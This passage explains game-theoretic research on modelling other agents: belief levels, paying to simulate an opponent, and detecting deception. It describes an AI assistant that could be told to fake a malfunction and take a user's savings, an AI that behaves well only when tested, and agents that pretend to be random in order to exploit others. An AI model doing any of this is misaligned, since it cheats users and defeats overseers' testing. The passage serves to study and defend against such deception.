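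De Weerd and colleagues' agents avoid most of this harm by adjusting how much they rely on each level. An agent's confidence in a level rises when that level predicts the opponent's move correctly and falls when it doesn't. At a learning speed of 0.6, for example, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 or drops to 0.36. Confidence in a level doesn't rise if a lower level made the same correct prediction, so a second-order agent facing a zero-order opponent soon starts to play like a first-order agent. In the experiments, agents two or more orders above their opponents did about as well as those one order above.

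This adaptation can be too slow when *j* is also adapting. It protects *i* from overestimating *j* but doesn't reduce the amount of computation, because *i* must compute every level's prediction to find out which ones help.

A language model may be able to follow deeply nested beliefs, such as what A thinks B thinks, without benefiting from it. A survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), cites work in which language models outperformed people on questions about sixth-order beliefs, and other work in which simple changes to a question made models fail. The survey covers GPT-4 and other models of that period, which newer models have since replaced. Correct answers to nested-belief questions show that a model can track the levels in a story, but the sixth level might not change the model's best move in a game, and the model might not choose the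 right depth for its opponent.

### Paying to see the other player's move

In the games so far, simulation affects *j* only through *i*'s choices. But if *j* knows that *i* might simulate it, *j* may change its behaviour in advance. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this in games where one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's exact move before choosing its own.

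In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble could instead instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take everything. Without simulation, Alice expects this and declines. Bobble then gives her access to part of the AI's source code, which she can have a programmer run in a sandbox for $7,000. These are the payoffs to Alice and Bobble, in thousands of dollars.

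| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust only if the AI cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Bobble, the AI, can't cooperate every time in equilibrium. If it did, Alice would trust it blindly instead of paying to simulate it, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. Alice can't simulate every time either, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would be wasting her money. Both therefore have to randomise, each in a way that leaves the other indifferent between two options.

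Let $d$ be the probability that Bobble's AI defects, and $c$ the price of simulation. Trusting blindly earns Alice $25(1 - d) - 100d$ on average, and simulating earns her $25(1 - d) - c$. These are equal when

$$100d = c, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{c}{100} = 0.07$$

Let $t$ be the probability that Alice trusts blindly, and suppose she simulates the rest of the time. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 either way. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so Bobble is indifferent when $150t = 25$, or $t = 1/6$. Alice simulates five times in six, and Bobble still defects 7% of the time. Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so both do better than if she walked out.

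The equation $100d = c$ is another instance of the value-of-computation rule. Simulating saves Alice 100 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth $100d$ to her on average. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a player simulates sometimes but not always, the value of the information must equal the cost of simulating.

### When a lower price doesn't help

Alice simulates five times in six at every price between 0 and 20, because Bobble's payoffs determine that rate and the price doesn't affect them. A lower price instead makes Bobble, the AI, defect less often. If the price falls from 7 to 1, the defection rate falls from 7% to 1% and Alice's expected gain rises from 16.25 to 23.75, while Bobble still gets 25. Above a price of 20, Alice would rather walk out than simulate.

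A low simulation cost doesn't guarantee cooperation. At every positive cost, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks out without simulating, because she is unlikely to discover a cooperator. At a cost of 7, this holds as long as Bobble cooperates no more than 28% of the time, since the expected benefit of simulating is then at most 0.28 × 25 = 7.

In other games, the ability to simulate hurts the player who has it. In the next table, the modelling agent *i* chooses a row, *j* chooses a column, and *i*'s payoff comes first.

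| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for *j* whatever *i* does, so *i* plays Down and gets 2. If *i* always simulates *j* first, *j* can play Right and rely on *i* to see this and respond with Up. Agent *j* then gets 2 instead of 1, and *i* gets 1 instead of 2. When simulation is free but optional, both outcomes are possible in equilibrium. If someone pays *i* to simulate, only the outcome that is worse for *i* remains.

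The ability to simulate can also leave both players worse off. Suppose *i* invites *j* to start a business that will earn each of them 100, and *j* will protect the money with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send *i* to jail, so *i* doesn't try, and *j* accepts. But if *i* can simulate *j*'s choice of password, it can steal the money and end up with 200 minus the cost of the simulation. *i* gains from doing this whenever the simulation costs less than 100. *j* would then expect to lose 10 from the business, so it refuses, and each player misses out on 100.

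Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes few resources can let both players gain when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In zero-sum games, simulation can never help the simulated player. For games in general, it is computationally hard to decide whether simulation introduces an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players.

These results all assume a perfectly accurate simulation that reveals even the outcome of *j*'s random choices. A partial simulation is much less useful, because it might show Alice only that the AI defects 7% of the time, which she already knows in equilibrium, and not whether it will defect this time. Even a simulation that predicted individual defections would need to be quite reliable to change Bobble's behaviour. If it missed more than one defection in six, defecting would earn Bobble more than 25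 on average even if Alice ran it every time.

As with recursive joint simulation, the AI must also be unable to tell whether it is in the sandbox. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point out that this is hard to ensure because the agent must also forget whether it has already acted in a simulation. They compare an AI system that behaves well only during tests to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests. Their benchmark includes problems about testing agents in simulation, where the agent can't tell some of its situations apart. Finding the best strategy in such problems is NP-hard in general, so working out what a test will reveal can also take a lot of computation.

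### How a deeper agent misleads a shallower one

A *j* that simulates more levels than *i* can exploit *i*'s shallow model, even if *i* correctly weighs the gains from each level when facing ordinary opponents. *j* can work out what *i* will infer from each action, then choose actions that mislead *i*. *i* can lose much more this way than from an occasional bad prediction.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, *j* receives one unit of money and offers *i* a share, in multiples of 0.1. If *i* accepts, they split the money that way, and if *i* refuses, both get nothing.

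Agent *i* considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as possible, but will raise a low offer if *i* refuses it, up to different limits. Agent *i* infers the type of the sender, *j*, by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. It gains by refusing low offers from the two types that respond to refusals, but refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so *i* accepts whatever that sender offers.

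The real *j*, which is none of these types, simulates *i*'s inference and pretends to be random. It first makes a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would be unlikely to make. Suppose *i* gives each type equal odds and assumes that the greedy types choose by softmax with a precision of 10. An opening offer of 0.5 then has a probability of about 0.004 from either greedy type and 0.09 from a random sender, so *i*'s belief that *j* is random jumps from 0.33 to 0.91. *j* then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes low offers as readily as high ones, so *i* continues to believe that *j* is random and accepts them. The deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than *i* expected.

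One more level would not let *i* detect this trick, because in this framework an agent models only opponents one level below itself. Since *j* is one level above *i*, *i* would need two more levels. Even then, a *j* with still more levels could mislead it. In a second, zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues gave the victim those two extra levels, and it detected the deception and exploited the deceiver. The deceiver couldn't explain this response with its own model, so it attributed the response to random noise.

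### An alarm for behaviour the model can't explain

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on *i*'s list with each other. If all of them fit badly, the least bad one still ends up with most of the probability. Alon and colleagues' remedy, the ℵ-IPOMDP (read "aleph"), adds a separate test of whether each candidate fits the evidence at all. The test has two parts:

1. **Typical behaviour.** Agent *i* uses its model of each candidate to sample many sequences of actions, and checks whether *j*'s real sequence resembles them. For the ultimatum game, it compresses each sequence with the file-compression program gzip. A sender that repeats the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses much better than random offers do.
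2. **Expected reward.** Agent *i* also samples the total reward it would have received from each candidate by now. If its real total is unusually low or high, the candidate fails.

The setting δ controls how strict the test for typical behaviour is, and ω controls how strict the test for reward is. A candidate that fails either test is excluded for the rest of the game. Once every candidate has failed, *i* concludes that it has no model for *j* and stops using its beliefs about *j*. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every later offer. In the zero-sum game, it plays the action with the best worst-case payoff.

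The deceiver in these experiments knows exactly how the alarm works and can predict when it will go off. It still pretends to be random, but now has to vary its offers and give *i* a total that a random sender could plausibly have given. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to *i*'s fell by more than 40%. In the zero-sum game, the deeper agent had previously gained at the other's expense, but switching to the safe action brought both players' payoffs to zero.

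A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean *i* earns more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and some cut *i*'s reward from the less greedy deceiver by more than half compared with no alarm. The greedier deceiver stopped making worthwhile offers unless the settings were loose. No combination was best against every kind of sender.

False alarms are the other drawback. With ω = 0.3, the reward test accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so a truly random sender is more likely to fail than pass in any one round. A single failure sets off the alarm permanently, and the refusals that follow can't influence a random sender. In the experiments, strict settings sharply reduced *i*'s earnings from random senders. The alarm can also go off because *i* has the wrong priors, *j* made a noisy choice, or *j* reasons *less* deeply than *i* assumed.

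The defence takes little computation, though. Agent *i* reuses the models it already has, draws samples from them and compresses some short sequences, without adding a level. An agent running a partial simulation could apply the same test to its candidates for *j*'s preferences and transition model. Whether it should depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose the alarm gains *i* 1 unit over a game with a deceiver, but goes off wrongly in a quarter of games with honest partners and loses *i* 4 units each time. The average loss with an honest partner is then also 1 unit, so the alarm is worth using only if more than half of *i*'s partners are deceivers. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 40, *i* would break even if one partner in eleven were a deceiver.

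Refusing everything is also a drastic response when the model might simply be wrong. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence. They also suggest that *i* could use a shallow model by default and switch to a deeper one only after seeing evidence that the shallow one had failed. They haven't tested this, and warn that it could lead to an arms race that takes a lot of computation, since *j* can add levels too.
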